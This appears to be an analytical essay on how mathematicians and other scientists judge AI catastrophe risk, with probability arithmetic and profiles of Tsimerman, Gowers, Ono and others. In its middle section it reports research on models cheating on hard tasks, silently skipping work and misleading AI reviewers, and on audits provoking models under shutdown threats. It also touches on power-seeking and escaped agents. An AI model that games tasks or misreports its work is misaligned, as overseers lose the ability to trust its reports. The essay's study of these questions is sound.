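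Several critics think the physical world is a bigger obstacle than people alarmed about AI acknowledge. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, had to arrive on a USB drive. Xing notes that blueprints for chemical weapons are already online and that supply-chain controls keep the weapons rare. Michael Vermeer and colleagues at the Rand Corporation studied extinction by nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that they could not rule out any of the three, but that each would require human action and anyone attempting it would face significant constraints.

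Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answers that people already ask AI systems which laboratory experiments to run, so a much smarter system could trick someone into making a virus and releasing it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the details hardly matter, because an AI that kept improving itself would find methods no human has imagined. Khlaaf objects that nobody can test a claim like that. Soares's claim also depends on the earlier step about growth, so anyone who doubts that AI will improve that far has no separate reason to accept that it would get round the physical obstacles. Larsen's argument assumes less, since it requires only a persuasive system and a careless person.

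The next step concerns harmful aims, which may belong to a user or to the AI itself. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that these two routes to catastrophe assume different capabilities. A system may be able to help a terrorist long before it could defeat humanity by itself. A scientist can learn from her own sessions whether a model will help with dangerous work in her field, but not what other people want to do with it.

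In the other version, the system itself has aims that conflict with ours. The main argument for expecting this to lead to catastrophe is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as power and resources, are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system will seek them whatever its other aims are. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong form of this idea, and that the leading defences do not establish one. Showing that power is often useful does not establish that AI systems will pursue it until they have disempowered humanity.

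One reply comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its safety methods. He expects developers to train AI systems on long tasks such as running a business. This training would reward a system for gathering money and influence, so it could produce power-seeking even if no general law of intelligence does. But in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written in late 2025, he says that developers had not yet done much of it. Cappelen and colleagues add that AI systems and humans would compete for scarce resources and for control. One of their critics pointed out that competition can stop well short of destruction. They reply that they doubt humanity could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than itself, but this answer, too, works only for someone who already expects AI to become that powerful.

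The last step is safeguards. A scientist sees some of them work, for example when a model refuses a request or when she catches an error herself, but most users never see the rare failures. The optimists' best argument is that safeguards don't have to work the first time. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. He says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can fail many times and learn from it, because progress is smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage.

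Cappelen and colleagues argue that most safeguards depend on something fallible, such as a human monitor or an off switch, and that small risks add up over time. If safeguards had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the total risk would be about 2% over twenty years and 63% over a thousand. The argument is therefore much stronger for the distant future than for a scientist's lifetime, unless the yearly risk rises as the systems improve, which Cappelen and colleagues expect.

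Mitchell blames the agent incidents of 2026 on people who failed to set up safe tests. That may well be right, but it does not make the last step less likely, because carelessness is one way safeguards fail.

### The arithmetic

Multiplying six probabilities would give a misleadingly exact answer. Carlsmith warned in 2022 that people tend to treat the steps of such an argument as less correlated than they are, and that a longer list of steps lowers the total because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. Six steps at 80% each give 26%. If you split each step in two and give every half 80%, you get 7% for the same argument.

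It is clearer to use two factors. Let C be the arrival, within some period, of AI that matches human experts across nearly all intellectual work, and let D be a catastrophe. Then

risk = P(C) × P(D|C),

where P(D|C) is the probability of catastrophe if C happens. The first three steps of the argument mostly determine P(C), and the last three P(D|C).

The formula leaves out any catastrophe that happens without C. A fuller version would add P(not C) × P(D|not C) to cover cases such as a terrorist getting decisive help from a system that is good at biology and mediocre at everything else. The omission matters more to a biologist thinking about misuse than to a mathematician thinking about loss of control.

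The numbers in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

| Scientist's position | P(C) | P(D given C) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before using a frontier model | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1% |
| After use, impressed by its ability | 0.8 | 0.05 | 4% |
| Completely certain that C will happen | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| After use, impressed by its ability and its behaviour | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.8% |
| Expected C all along, before use | 0.9 | 0.05 | 4.5% |
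| Expected C all along, after use | 0.98 | 0.05 | 4.9% |

A scientist who moves from the first row to the second has changed her mind dramatically about AI, but her estimate of the risk has risen only from 1% to 4%. While P(D|C) stays at 0.05, her estimate can't exceed 5%, however impressive the next model is, because P(C) can't exceed 1.

The fourth row describes a scientist who had the same success with the same model and came away less worried. The session convinced her that expert-level AI is coming, but the model was so helpful and easy to correct that she cut P(D|C) from 0.05 to 0.01. Her risk judgement fell from 1% to 0.8%. Because P(C) had quadrupled, her risk judgement could fall only if P(D|C) dropped below a quarter of its original value, or 0.0125, so a scientist who was only slightly reassured would end up more worried.

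Someone who already expected C hardly changes her estimate of the risk, because she had already counted most of it. Carlsmith returned to the subject in a May 2023 essay, using an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall would kill you, so you put your risk of dying at 8%. A mile on, you see no sign saying "No waterfall", so you become certain there is one, and your estimate rises to 10%. You could have predicted that you would probably grow more worried, but only by two percentage points.

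The formula can also expose estimates that a person doesn't believe. In his report, Carlsmith originally gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. Dividing the first by the second gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI exists. He realised this meant that, faced with machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be 92% confident of surviving them. He expected to be much more frightened than that, and decided that his 5% was too low.

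Suppose a scientist says she went from 1% to 30% after a model proved her lemma. If she started in the first row, a higher opinion of the model's ability cannot take her to 30%. She may have separate evidence about P(D|C), such as news of escaped agents, or 0.05 may never have been her real view. Carlsmith recognises the second explanation in himself. The models of early 2023 were in line with his forecasts of rapid improvement, but he still felt a gut-level surprise when he first played with them. For subjects like this, he tends to trust the reaction he has up close, and he thinks people should try to anticipate it. His counterexample is someone afraid of flying, who will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane but should not adjust her estimate in advance to match.

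He also notes that if your beliefs are consistent, you can't think it more than 50% likely that new evidence will double your probability of something, or more than 25% likely that it will quadruple it. So the scientist in the first row should have thought she had at most a 25% chance of ending up in the second. If she had been fairly sure that the next model would impress her that much, her P(C) should have been higher before she tried it.

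P(D|C) may change when P(C) rises, even if the model's behaviour gives her no evidence about whether C would lead to D. After seeing a model solve her problem, she may expect C in five years instead of fifteen. That would leave less time to develop safeguards, which is a reason to raise P(D|C) as well. But if she never doubted that C would come eventually, her estimate of the total long-run risk may barely change.

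### What ordinary use can reveal about a model's aims

The 0.8% in the table depends on treating helpful behaviour today as evidence about much more capable systems later. How good is that evidence?

How much helpful behaviour should lower a scientist's P(D|C), her probability of catastrophe given expert-level AI, depends on how much more likely she would be to see that behaviour if such AI were going to be safe than if it were going to be catastrophic. Lowering P(D|C) from 0.05 to 0.01 changes the odds of catastrophe from 1:19 to 1:99, so she would have to be about five times as likely to see helpful behaviour in the safe case. Ordinary sessions probably don't come close. No company wants to sell a model that is hostile to its customers, so she would expect polite, useful answers either way. If she thinks such answers are 99% likely in the safe case and 90% likely in the dangerous one, seeing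 them lowers her estimate from 5% to only about 4.6%. A hundred more sessions of the same kind add little, since they mostly repeat the same test.

Some researchers think the behaviour of current models is much stronger evidence than this, because earlier theories led them to expect worse. In *Alignment will happen by default*, Garriga-Alonso asks why models would suddenly start thinking of taking over if they never have yet. He believes they understand human values fairly well because they learned from human writing. Carlsmith's more guarded case in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is that even if a messy mix of strange drives produces today's good behaviour, a similar mix could plausibly produce behaviour at least as good in more powerful systems. There is also some experimental evidence that good behaviour carries over, since OpenAI reports that training a model to act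 beneficially in one domain improved its behaviour in unrelated ones.

In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend). According to Transformer, he is hopeful about using weaker AI systems to monitor stronger ones, particularly because current models are more aligned than he expected. Unless he also became much less confident that powerful AI is coming, his P(D|C) must have dropped sharply. But he works on AI risk, so his change of view doesn't show that briefly using a chatbot should have the same effect on scientists who don't.

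Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, bases his optimism on tests that ordinary users never run. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he describes audits in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving, for instance by threatening to shut it down unless it harms people, and a third judges the result. He had been nervous in early 2025, when several heavily trained models cheated and deceived. Later models did much better, and simple changes to training fixed some of the problems. But he says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what the models produce, and that many current methods will no longer work in the same way once they can't.

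Hubinger makes a similar distinction. He thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, but he remains very worried because they have not faced the situations that would make alignment hard. He divides the danger into parts and considers each separately. In early 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance of catastrophe from just training ever larger models to predict text. After nearly two more years of such training, he lowered that to 1–5%. He had given a 20–25% chance of catastrophe from training models for long tasks in the real world, and he still considers that the most serious threat, since there is barely any evidence yet to test it. A scientist who sees a model behave well could likewise lower her estimate for only the part of P(D|C) that this behaviour tests.

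Owain Evans, who studies how models come to behave badly, also considers today's alignment impressive. But in Qureshi's summary of an interview with him, he says future systems will have to be far more reliable because they will make decisions with much more at stake. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky are more sceptical. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a model's friendly answers to questions about friendliness are not much evidence that it is friendly, and that people should look at how it behaves in strange, high-pressure situations.

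Research can create mild versions of such situations. A mathematician who talks through a proof line by line with a model sees each error soon after the model makes it. If she gives an agent a large, vaguely specified job and comes back the next morning, the agent has had many chances to cut corners, and she may have only its report to judge by. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, often works this way. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 a small research project that included reproducing a published paper. The model often skipped substantial parts without saying so. When he then asks a model whether it followed all the instructions, it typically admits at once that it didn't. On very difficult jobs, agents quite often cheated, and their reports sometimes convinced the other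 AI systems he had assigned to review the work.

Greenblatt says a human colleague who behaved like this would strike him as pathologically dishonest. But he has not seen the models tell direct, obviously intentional lies, and he doesn't think they are secretly pursuing a coherent plan. He guesses that training rewarded them for appearing to succeed on tasks that are hard to check. He expects people who work closely with a model on routine programming to see much less of this behavior.

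Leike's audits had rated the same Opus 4.5 as the best-behaved Claude model so far. Leike and Greenblatt may both be right, since an audit that tries to provoke blackmail may not catch a model that leaves out the hardest third of a project without saying so. Greenblatt admits that it is often unclear whether the cause is bad aims or just limited ability. A mathematician who finds a false lemma in a model's confident proof has the same difficulty. A better test is for her to give an agent a job she can check, then compare its report with its logs to see whether it disclosed the parts it knew it had skipped.

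The results would mainly be evidence about the model she tested. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be much rarer within a year on similar work, though he expected it to persist where even experts struggle to judge the answer. He calls current behaviour "some evidence" about how alignment will go, and says the relationship is complicated. Seeing that behaviour can still raise or lower a scientist's P(D|C). Suppose two scientists both put P(C) at 0.8 after using the same model. One has only chatted with it and lowers P(D|C) from 0.05 to 0.01, while the other has read its agent logs and raises it to 0.1. They agree about what the model can do, but their estimates of the risk are now 0.8% and 8%.

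## What alarmed scientists are alarmed about

Few scientists who say publicly that AI alarms them give a probability for any harm, but most say which harm they fear. Most of those who have spoken at length are mathematicians, and they are mainly afraid for mathematics.

### Careers, credit and reliable proofs

Ken Ono, a number theorist who then held an endowed chair at the University of Virginia, went to Berkeley in May 2025 to help write problems for FrontierMath. He recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that he was very sceptical beforehand, because earlier versions of ChatGPT had wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.8. At the meeting he put research-level questions to o4-mini, an OpenAI model. Its answers weren't always correct, but they made the right points and referred to the right papers. He thought a beginning graduate student would need three or four months, or perhaps a year, to converse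 at that level.

He was depressed that June and July. The model had read all his papers, and his next one would largely depend on what he had been thinking about for 30 years. He took some comfort in the last 3–5% of the effort, when a mathematician has to find an elegant argument or do a calculation that no model can look up. But he wondered whether his career had come down to finding problems where that last part was all he could do.

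His mood changed when he thought about where his effort went. He estimates that about 90% of a mathematician's mental effort goes into crafting solutions, which may fill only a third of a paper. The rest restates or frames what people already know, and AI could take over much of that while he checked its work. He concluded that this was not the end of mathematics, and joined Axiom Math, a start-up that builds tools for checking proofs. He owns shares in Axiom, which gives him a reason to sound optimistic. He gives no sign of having lowered his opinion of the models, so he felt despair in June and a new sense of purpose some months later while holding much the same view of what they could do. He still objects to scientists who use AI to triple their output of papers, but the interview does not cover mass harm.

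By the summer of 2026 many more mathematicians had been through something similar. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* lists the results behind their unease: the unit-distance counterexample in May, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture from Anthropic's Claude Fable in July, and OpenAI's ten solved problems at the start of August. Coda Story spoke to more than a dozen leading mathematicians for a report published later in August. Miek Messerschmidt, of the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, had given Claude a problem that had stumped him, and Claude solved it within 30 minutes. He was relieved to be rid of a dead end, and disconcerted by what Claude could do so quickly.

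The worries Coda Story collected were mostly about jobs, credit, students who no longer learn properly, and companies that might restrict access to models mathematicians had come to depend on. Tasmin Chu, a PhD student at Caltech, called language models "an existential threat to the mathematical community". Like Klowden and Tao, she used "existential" to describe a threat to a profession. Max Weinreich of the City University of New York argues that mathematicians should not use AI at all, partly because of the environmental and financial risks of the AI boom. The story mentions extinction only as a fear of the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman and of the "doomers" whose views it associates with his.

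The most prominent collective statement of these worries is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026). It grew out of a conference in Leiden in September 2025, and a working group then spent eight months on the text. The group sets out five threats:

- Models produce plausible proofs that are wrong. Putting a proof into computer code doesn't fully solve this, because the code may not express what the mathematician meant.
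- Models repeat published ideas without citing them.
- Institutions may reward the use of AI for its own sake, which would disadvantage researchers who lack access to it or refuse to use it.
- Companies announce results in press releases before anyone else can evaluate them.
- Research may drift towards questions that suit automation, and mathematicians may permanently lose their broader understanding of the field.

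Jim Portegies, who convened the group, was especially bothered by secrecy. In 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems. Sloman (2026) reports in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that more than a year passed before the methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

All five threats are research-quality or professional risks. The working group then mentions warfare, mass surveillance, political disruption and environmental damage, and says that mathematicians who fail to act may become complicit. It also asks governments to regulate the AI industry. War and surveillance are serious misuse risks, but the group does not mention human extinction or AI systems escaping human control.

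People can also sign the Leiden Declaration without having a high opinion of the models. One of its recommendations for policymakers is headed "Don't believe the hype". The working group also calls it an industry assumption that skill at proving theorems will extend to reasoning in general. This assumption is the second of the six steps from a solved problem to catastrophe, and someone who rejects it can be very worried about mathematics without worrying much about extinction. Michael Harris of Columbia University, a member of the group, says in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) that both optimists and pessimists worry about publicity that distorts the purpose of mathematics.

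Some supporters of the declaration avoid the models altogether. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who directs the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics, called the declaration wonderful and timely. He says in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that he develops his mathematical ideas without AI, just as he would not want AI to educate his children. Hands-on use can't explain his alarm, and we can't tell from a list of signatures how many other supporters also avoid the models.

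### Proofs that nobody understands

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a 166-page proof that it can. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, says about ten thousand software agents took 88 hours to produce the proof and that 616,000 lines of Lean code certify it. When he wrote soon afterwards, nobody had publicly said they had read the whole proof.

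Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of the Courant Institute in New York had described a year's work with Levent Alpöge on the same problem. They also had help from machines, and were extending work that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had done with pencil and paper. Gamburd says OpenAI's system also assembled its strategy from a human research programme, and he calls the whole affair "low" and "dishonest". He contrasts how easily one person could explain each result to another. Buckmaster explained the main ideas of his result to Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call.

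In their letter, published three days after the announcement, 25 Fields medallists object to AI companies racing to solve famous problems to show what their models can do (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). They say that mathematics is also meant to advance the "conceptual understanding and insight" of the people who practise it, and that the "mass production" of proofs by AI endangers this. They describe their dispute as part of "broader alignment issues" that affect other professions and "the whole of society". In the passages Howlett quotes, the misaligned goals are those of the companies. "The whole of society" could cover almost anything, including catastrophe, but none of those passages mentions mass death or AI systems that people can't control.

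Tao, who uses AI in his own research, was among the signatories. He had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. On 24 July, according to Coda Story, he told the mathematicians' congress in Philadelphia that AI tools would keep improving, and that people would be left with the harder work of understanding and explaining the proofs. By 9 September, he was calling the video "that infamous advertisement" on his blog. He wrote that the situation had become markedly worse, and that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous AI "regardless of their actual value to society".

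Tao, an experienced user, took two different positions less than two months apart. He had rated the models' capabilities highly throughout, and he attributed his new concern to the companies' behaviour, which he could have observed without using the models. Howlett reports that other mathematicians had been growing unhappy for some time. A group of them was already setting up the Association for Human Mathematics before the Navier–Stokes news.

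Gamburd links capability and harm more closely. He ranks proofs by how much of them a person has followed. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken needed a computer to check nearly two thousand cases of the four-colour theorem, but people had devised the strategy and understood it. The same was true of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, which a formal proof checker verified in 2014. OpenAI's 166 pages go a step further because nobody supervised how the strategy was put together, though people can presumably still read them. Gamburd expects the next step to be proofs too long and tangled for anyone to understand in a lifetime. He argues that training encourages this because a proof checker rewards a correct proof whether or not a person can follow it.

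Gamburd thinks much more than a profession is at stake. In his view, mathematics showed for three centuries that people could have knowledge that didn't depend on authority, because anyone patient enough could follow a proof. If we have to take theorems on trust from a machine, we lose that example. His fear is about society, but it concerns understanding rather than survival. It follows almost directly from a judgement about what AI can do. A system that proves important theorems in a form nobody can understand already causes the harm he describes, even if it has no aims of its own and no safeguard fails.

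### Gowers and the wish for a slower pace

Timothy Gowers attended the Leiden conference but did not sign the declaration, which had over 3,000 signatories by the summer of 2026. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he explains that he was glad the declaration existed but was uncertain about several of its confident claims. He says his views keep changing, largely because the speed of the models' progress has surprised him. He now expects AI to become better than people at every part of solving mathematical problems, and perhaps at posing them and building theories too. He thinks this might happen within two or three years, but that mathematicians could be lucky and get quite a bit longer.

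Some of this comes from experience. After his May test of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, he twice saw GPT 5.6 Pro solve, in a single attempt, a problem he liked and had thought hard about. Both times, his younger collaborators had prompted the model with his approval. He says the experience was strange and not particularly pleasant, but he was also quite pleased to see the problems solved, as he has been when another mathematician solved a problem he was fond of.

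His experience seems to have moved two of his risk judgements in opposite directions. He worries less about research quality, specifically plausible false proofs, than he did in September 2025, because the best models now make things up much less and software has become better at translating proofs into Lean. This change comes partly from hands-on use, as he had just used one such system, Aristotle, to formalise a complicated paper without knowing any Lean.

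Gowers worries much more about his profession. He asks readers to imagine a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. The books and papers would survive, but no one would know what to do with them, and reviving the subject would take decades. He fears AI could have a similar effect more slowly. If people lose the motivation to spend years becoming experts, in a decade or two the literature may be much larger and the community that understands it gone.

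He is less attached to some of the things the declaration's supporters want to protect. He suggests that people might come to accept theorems not being named after mathematicians, as they accept that stars aren't named after astronomers. Someone who explains an AI's solution so that others can learn from it might deserve more credit than the person who prompted the AI. But whenever anyone proposes a future role like this for humans, a pessimistic side of him wonders why AI couldn't do it too. A later ChatGPT, for example, might write the ideal textbook for each reader.

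In the essay, he mentions danger outside mathematics only twice, in passing. He writes that a model capable of steering many people towards the same topics would "raise all sorts of safety issues". He also writes that somebody might object to the use of papers as training data for fear that mathematical ability will carry over to "much more dangerous reasoning ability", but he doesn't say that he shares this fear. He was replying to a declaration about mathematics, so his silence on extinction is only weak evidence that he doesn't worry about it.

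Gowers would have preferred AI to develop more slowly, though he sees no practical way to slow it down. Many people who fear catastrophe also want slower development. Asking mathematicians whether they would like AI to slow down therefore wouldn't show whether those who say yes fear for their subject or for their lives.

### Tsimerman and the fear of extinction

Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto is the clearest case of a leading mathematician whose stated fear is catastrophe. In July 2026 he won a Fields Medal for work in number theory and algebraic geometry, and a few hours later he announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on safety. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reports that he considers AI safety the most important question of our time and thought the best place to work on it was a company that builds the models. He also welcomed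 an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked for the means to pause or slow development in the United States.

He published his concern a year before the medal. In their July 2025 paper, Critch and Tsimerman set out ways in which AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans. They sort these possible events into five categories by who, if anyone, intended to kill: a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself or no one. They point out that humanity has to avoid all five.

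Critch and Tsimerman illustrate the categories with stories because people who hear warnings of extinction often ask how it would happen. In the unintentional one, companies let language models handle their correspondence, robots take over most jobs and gain legal rights, and humans end up with little money or political power. Land earns more from solar panels than from crops, and most of the remaining humans starve. In the story about states, governments program their drone fleets to retaliate if an enemy crosses certain lines. One automatic counterattack then sets off another until almost everyone is dead. These stories depend on who holds economic and military power, and a model's skill at mathematics plays little part in them. Critch and Tsimerman do not think such futures are inevitable.

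Tsimerman's fullest account of how his view of AI changed is in a Wall Street Journal profile, which appeared in Hebrew as Globes' *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026). For most of his career, he expected AI to become more powerful but never really believed it would reach its present level. He especially doubted that a machine could reproduce intuition and creativity. A few moments over the past decade made him reconsider, and trying ChatGPT in 2022 changed his mind completely. If it could talk about chocolate and write a poem, he thought, why shouldn't it talk about mathematics and write equations? He became convinced that such systems would be extremely powerful and, according to the profile, soon began to fear they would be too powerful.

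In this account, Tsimerman first used AI, then judged it more capable, and came to fear catastrophe as a result. That is the sequence in question, but his use was nothing like testing a model on a problem from his own research. The first ChatGPT could not help with that, and it was easy to be unimpressed by it, as Donald Knuth was a few months later. Tsimerman seems to have learned more from the range of its answers than from their quality, and he extrapolated from there.

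His account to New Scientist, which Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026) summarises in Hungarian, sounds more gradual. He says he waited for years to see whether the technology would become as useful and serious as some researchers claimed. Since then he has started using it himself and watched it solve problems he might have worked on. Both accounts can be true if ChatGPT convinced him in 2022 of what was coming and he then waited to see when it would arrive. But he gave both in the summer of 2026, looking back, and no statement from before 2022 is available to show how likely he then thought it was that AI would kill everyone.

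His experiences with AI in research came after the paper. He recently asked a model to help generalise one of his arguments, and it found a mistake instead. He told the Journal that he would have been very impressed if a student or collaborator had done that, and that the model couldn't have done it a year earlier. In May 2026 OpenAI's model settled the unit-distance problem, which he had tried to solve himself. OpenAI published 125 pages of reasoning, which he found exhausting by page 12. These events may well have made him more certain and helped him decide to change jobs, but they can't have caused a concern he had already published.

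Tsimerman had other influences too. His co-author Critch, an old friend from maths camp, works at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, so Tsimerman had someone close to him who took these risks seriously. According to Qubit, he also points to recent safety incidents, including an OpenAI agent capable of hacking that got loose the day before the congress. His last doctoral students were about to finish, which made it a natural time to leave.

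Tsimerman fears for mathematics as well. He told Quanta Magazine (*Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else*, 2026) that AI will be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He has stopped taking graduate students because he worries they would be preparing for a career that may not exist. He has always loved being the first to solve a problem, and he doubts the work will mean as much to people like him once machines do it better. But his plans are a response to the larger danger. He wants mathematicians to study how groups of AI agents behave and to prove that they won't act in unintended ways, because "the stakes are super high".

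By September, Tsimerman and Critch had founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute with an initial ten million dollars from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, Jackson reports in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*. She says Tsimerman did this instead of taking the OpenAI job. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, says he took leave from Toronto to work at OpenAI and is now the institute's scientific director. The institute plans to work with OpenAI and other AI companies, and will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. Tsimerman says that current safety practice amounts to asking a model to be good, checking whether it is, and stopping there if it behaves for long enough. He would prefer tests in which a model cannot take certain actions until some other condition holds, though he admits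 this is much easier to say than to do.

Ono and Tsimerman both moved from a university to an AI company, or announced that they would, but for quite different reasons. Ono had decided that AI could make mathematicians more creative, while Tsimerman thought it might kill everyone. One mathematics professor told Coda Story off the record that Tsimerman's announcement was a "dick move". A Fields medallist who joins an AI company looks like a deserter to people who mainly fear that these companies are damaging mathematics, but people who fear extinction can think he has gone where he can do the most good.

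### Häggström and Smith

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, was writing about the dangers of very advanced AI long before any model could do mathematical research. His opinion of what the models can do has risen too. In a panel discussion on 2 March 2023, he suggested that AI might write a passable PhD dissertation in mathematics within a couple of years. A computer science professor in the audience thought this preposterous, and two years later it had not happened. In *A paradigm shift in mathematics*, published in May 2026, Häggström judged that AI had come very close to passing Gowers's test. His best guess was that within 6 to 12 months any PhD student who wanted to could produce a perfectly good thesis in a week.

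That is a big change in what he expected of the near future, but he draws conclusions from it only about mathematics. He mentions the other dangers in a single line, as AI risks he talks about more often and "that hit everyone equally". He already knew about them before Gowers's experiment. Like the scientist in the earlier calculation who expected expert-level AI all along, he had already taken most of the risk into account.

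Noah Smith trained as an economist and now writes for a living, so he isn't strictly an outside scientist. But he published his view of catastrophic risk in 2023, published a different one in 2026, and explained the difference, which almost nobody else has done. He changed his view because models can now write and run code. He compares the failure of AI-written farm software to E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which most of humanity starves when the machine that looks after everyone breaks down.

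Smith acknowledges in Noahpinion that such comparisons can be unreliable. When readers asked why his tone had darkened, he first answered that he was in a worse mood because his rabbit was sick. He had always expected something more intelligent to replace humans eventually, and his mood only made that sound gloomier. But his estimate of the danger that AI will kill people, rather than leave them comfortable and powerless, did rise.

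Smith still thinks that a system intelligent enough to control the whole physical world would probably conclude that peaceful coexistence was the better option. His worry has grown about less advanced AI, because people could come to depend on code they no longer know how to repair. Much of this worry falls under the part that the short version of the two-factor formula leaves out: a catastrophe without AI that matches experts at nearly everything. The reason he gives is a fact about what models can do, which he could have learned as easily from the news as from using one.

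### How often one alarm leads to the other

Ono, Messerschmidt, Gowers and Tsimerman describe being shaken by what a model did in front of them or for their collaborators. Only Tsimerman went on to worry about human extinction, and the model that prompted this was the first ChatGPT. The collective statements fit the same pattern. A declaration with some 3,000 signatures, for example, never mentions extinction.

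These cases don't show how often scientists come to fear catastrophe. Newspapers in several countries profiled a Fields medallist who thinks AI might kill everyone, but none profiled a mathematician who tried the same chatbot and wasn't alarmed, so the fear looks more common than it is. Group statements make it look rarer, because they tend to keep only what all the members can accept. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the Leiden working group, told Sloman that he didn't think he had ever seen so much debate over such a short text. Critch and Tsimerman also suggest that people may keep quiet about extinction even when they privately find it plausible, because raising it can seem "fantastical or aberrant".

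Still, it makes sense that most of the alarm is limited to the profession. When a model solves a problem that a mathematician spent months on, she needs no theory about AI to see that the harm to her work has already begun. To worry about catastrophe, she also needs a view about what very powerful systems, or the people using them, would do. Tsimerman has such a view, with five categories. A mathematician who doesn't, or who thinks expert-level AI would almost certainly be safe, can be as impressed as Tsimerman was and worry only about her students.

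Scientists in other fields might divide differently between fear for their profession and fear of misuse. Models can now do much of what mathematicians consider the main part of their job, and computers can check the results. Chemists still have to make the compound, so they may have less reason to fear for their profession. But they would know much better than mathematicians which dangerous compounds a model could help someone make.

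## Why regular use can leave a scientist unworried

Many scientists who use frontier models are not alarmed, even about their own profession. A reporter for Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 mathematicians at the July 2026 congress in Philadelphia and was surprised by how many were optimistic about AI's near-term effect on their work. Some optimists think the models are still too limited to be a threat, some think they are powerful but will remain tools, and others welcome their power.

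### What unworried users say

In September 2025 a computer scientist writing on the blog Computational Complexity (2025) gave GPT-5 something like a PhD student's oral exam and thought it would probably have passed. But the blogger had never got a language model to make real progress on an open question, and had seen few successes by anyone else. This was a fair comment at the time, but Aaronson posted his paper with a key step from GPT-5-Thinking the same month, and Ryu had his proof in October.

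The cryptographer Bruce Schneier and the mathematician Kasra Rafi made a more careful case for the models' limits in the Guardian in August 2026. About 40 leading mathematicians had met at OpenAI's offices that month to discuss the future of their profession, and most of what mathematicians were publishing on the subject was glum. In *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, Schneier and Rafi (2026) reply that the year's best results were relatively easy targets. To disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a model had to find one counterexample among a huge number of possibilities, and anyone could then check it quickly. The unit-distance result used ideas from algebraic number theory, and an expert in that field would probably have found it too, but had no reason to look. Schneier and Rafi have not yet seen a model build a substantial new theory to solve a problem.

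They argue from published results and don't describe using AI models themselves, so their essay is weak evidence about how using a model affects anyone. They also expect their argument to stop holding, because both are confident that AI will one day do the kind of creative work they find missing, and they guess that this will happen sooner rather than later. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof two weeks after the essay appeared, but the proof may not count against their argument if Gamburd is right that its strategy came from a human research programme.

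Believing that the models are limited lowers P(C), the chance that expert-level AI arrives within some period, but the size of the drop depends on the period. If a scientist thinks that models are five years away from building theories, that belief hardly lowers P(C) for the next twenty years. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI told Understanding AI that mathematicians often comment on what models can do now without asking where their abilities are heading. He thinks the evidence so far fits both a ceiling on those abilities and continued progress towards genuinely new mathematics. So it is reasonable to expect a ceiling, though a model's failure last month is a poor reason to expect one. It is also reasonable to distrust the industry's claims. The Leiden Declaration, for example, warns policymakers about hype.

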